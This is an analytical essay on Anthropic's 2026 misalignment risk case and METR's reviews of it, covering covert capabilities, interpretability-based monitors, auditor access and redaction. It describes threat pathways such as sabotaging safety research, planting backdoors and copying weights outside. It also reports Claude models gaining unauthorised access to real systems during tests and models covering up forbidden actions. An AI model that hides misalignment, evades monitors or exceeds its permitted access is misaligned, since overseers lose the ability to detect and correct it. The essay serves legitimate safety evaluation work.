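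Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models the company had on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal system that was slightly more capable overall. The misalignment section covers eight ways a model could use its access to cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code for later models to use, or copying its own weights to outside computers.

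The argument covers three kinds of misalignment that might arise naturally in training. For each, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
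| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |

Two further claims are that the list of eight pathways is sufficient and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Much of this depends on Anthropic's further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If the models lack this ability, a long period without signs of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but a misaligned model that had it would produce the same record.

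Suppose a reviewer initially gives a 5% probability to unknown, severe misalignment. Tests would detect it 95% of the time if the model could not hide it, and never if it could. After clean tests, the probability depends on how likely a misaligned model is to be able to hide:

| Chance that a misaligned model could hide | Probability of misalignment after clean tests | With a monitor that catches half of what the tests miss |
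|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The last column shows where interpretability could help. A monitor that reads activations could catch some of the cases that behavioural tests miss, which matters more as models become better at hiding misalignment. But the figure of one half is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real one on models that can hide their misalignment.

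Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. They come from experience with earlier models, experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave, the training process and an alignment assessment. If these reasons were independent, together they could be much stronger than any one of them. But experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are reassuring only if the models involved were not hiding anything, so strong covert capabilities would undermine both.

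None of the eight main claims in Anthropic's case is about a dictionary or a model's activations. Interpretability can contribute to the alignment assessment, as it did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, but it would be one kind of evidence for one of the four reasons supporting one claim. Anthropic's case is therefore very different from one that relies on a feature staying inactive. As worded, its main claims do not require anyone to verify that a dictionary is complete or that its codes are unique.

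Interpretability could matter more for one of the limitations Anthropic lists, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model can suspect it is being tested without mentioning it, so its written output can make such suspicion look rarer than it is. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, can give a rough measure of how often it occurs.

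### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

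A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is not very dangerous, whatever its goals. To copy itself to outside computers and keep running, for example, it would have to get past security, find money or computing power, and avoid discovery for a long time. If the plan had ten such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would succeed about 11% of the time. Many of the failed attempts would also leave evidence. This kind of argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, so METR's conclusion can't have depended much on interpretability evidence.

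But an argument from inability gets weaker as models become more capable. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete the same plan 60% of the time. The models in the report already have successors, and Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability is useful for ordinary work, but it would also help a model plan without leaving a written trace. As inability becomes harder to argue, a developer will need better evidence about safeguards or the model's goals, and Jurkovic and colleagues found the existing evidence on both less convincing than the evidence of inability.

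### The records behind a negative finding

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that we can't take for granted the premise that the developer has recorded everything. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

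Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

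The first search missed the fourth incident because the 141,000 transcripts it covered did not include the right ones, so a dictionary applied to the same transcripts would have missed it too. Safeguards can also have gaps in time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. A monitor that isn't running raises no alarms, so a safety case should include evidence that the monitor was running, such as results from regular test inputs that ought to trigger it.

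The same analysis reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic referred to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

People disagree about how much the incidents reveal about Claude's goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the matter could have been handled better.

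Part of the answer depends on whether the models had realised that the systems were real. Suppose investigators find that a feature labelled "real company" was active just before an attack. They could check this evidence by looking for the same realisation in the model's written reasoning, or by repeating the scenario with stronger and weaker hints to see whether its behaviour changes. If they find no such feature, they can't conclude that the model believed it was in a simulation unless they can also defend the premises for a silent feature. The dictionary would therefore be much more useful for showing that the model knew the systems were real than for showing that it didn't.

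### The access each check requires

For a closed model such as Claude, the checks an outsider can run depend on what the developer provides.

| What the auditor wants to check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness over all combinations of features | The dictionary |
| Uniqueness over combinations that occur | The dictionary, its encoder and recorded activations |
| Reproducibility | Enough activations for a second training run |
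| Completeness | A way to replace activations while the model runs, and texts that include the behaviour of concern |
| Use | A way to edit activations while the model runs |
| Where a suspicious feature came from | Training data for the model and the dictionary |
| Whether the records are complete | Usage logs and the monitoring system |

Most of these checks do not require a copy of the weights. Recording the activations of one layer of Pythia-160M over 512 million tokens takes about 0.8 terabytes, and a model with 16,000 dimensions would need about 16 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. To test completeness and use, the developer could run the auditor's code on its own computers and return the results. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer ran the code on the deployed model. As a safeguard, the auditor could send secret prompts to both the test system and the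 public service and compare their next-token probabilities, if the public service reveals them.

Jurkovic and colleagues had none of this access for their October review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not verify any of the interpretability evidence independently, because they could not retrain a dictionary or edit an activation with only a report.

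Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have access similar to that of employees, which is more than its other evaluators get. The company compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The METR staff can check a dictionary only if their access includes the tools for recording and editing activations, as well as documents and conversations with employees. They would also need time and computing power, since retraining a dictionary for a frontier model is a much larger job than retraining one for Pythia-160M.

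In mid-November, OpenAI described its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so at least one assessor has the expertise to examine a model's internals. But each agreement covers an agreed scope of work, and an assessor allowed to examine only one layer or one behaviour would be unable to support a general claim that nothing is wrong.

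### What the companies can redact

An outside assessor may see good evidence and still be unable to show it to anyone else. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the text it had redacted from the public version of a pilot report, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

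Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review of the misalignment argument or to veto its publication. It did neither, and METR reports that Anthropic's feedback changed none of METR's conclusions. Under the arrangement announced that month, Anthropic cannot veto reports by METR staff with employee-like access, but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

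Closer access can make an assessment better informed but harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. The report also lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

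METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers might have taken METR's word for a clear measurement, but when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence, other experts need to see it too. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

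Feature labels, activations and the passages that activate each feature can reveal training data and research methods, which a company may not want competitors to see. An assessor could publish the test code, the pass mark and the error rates without publishing the features, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the dictionary so that nobody could later replace it undetected. Outsiders would still have to trust the assessor about what the features mean.

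### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

Some researchers hoped to avoid these difficulties by understanding models almost completely. If they knew every important component and how it interacts with the others, they could say what a model lacks as well as what it has. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set the somewhat weaker goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Researchers have good reason to want this understanding because, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests and training are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different goals. Further behavioural tests might never reveal those goals.

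In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change and recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised when it was being tested, where simple steering of the activations worked better than more complex methods.

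Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way for researchers to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want. He still considers the field useful, and a tool that catches some problems is worth having even if it can't show that there are no others.

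*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach could combine the disadvantages of pursuing understanding and pursuing a metric. It argues that researchers still put great effort into studying a model's internals, but keep only the methods that beat easier ones on a metric, whether or not those methods improve understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, which can describe thoughts the model never had and don't show which part of an activation led to a description. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to the metric. A commenter on DeepMind's post defends basic research more broadly, on the grounds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used.

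The first objection is only partly convincing for safety cases. If a monitor has a measured error rate, a developer can use it without explaining how it works. But developers measure error rates on cases they already have, and auditing games suggest that these rates may not carry over to faults with a different origin. A developer who understood the mechanism might be able to predict which new cases the monitor would miss. The pragmatic approach of relying on measured error rates gives developers a usable number sooner, but they have less reason to trust it in new situations.

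Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for full understanding, but has moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

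Lindsey gives practical reasons to start using interpretability now. Reading what models write may become less effective as they do more of their thinking internally, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. These reasons don't make interpretability's negative findings more reliable, and a team under pressure to explain an incident may even be more inclined to accept the first plausible explanation it finds in a dictionary.

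Barez and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They list false confidence among the risks of interpretability, and treat interpretability as one source of evidence among many. The danger is greatest when a developer relaxes another safeguard because of a reassuring interpretability result. Suppose ordinary monitoring misses 10% of harmful actions. The developer adds a dictionary-based monitor that it believes will catch 80% of the rest, then cuts back ordinary monitoring to save money, which raises that monitoring's miss rate to 30%. The developer expects to miss 6% overall. If the new monitor actually catches only 10% of what reaches it, the overall miss rate is 27%, nearly three times the original 10%.

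If the developer had instead added the same monitor to its ordinary monitoring, it would have missed 9% of harmful actions rather than 10%. This small improvement does not depend on anyone having verified the dictionary.
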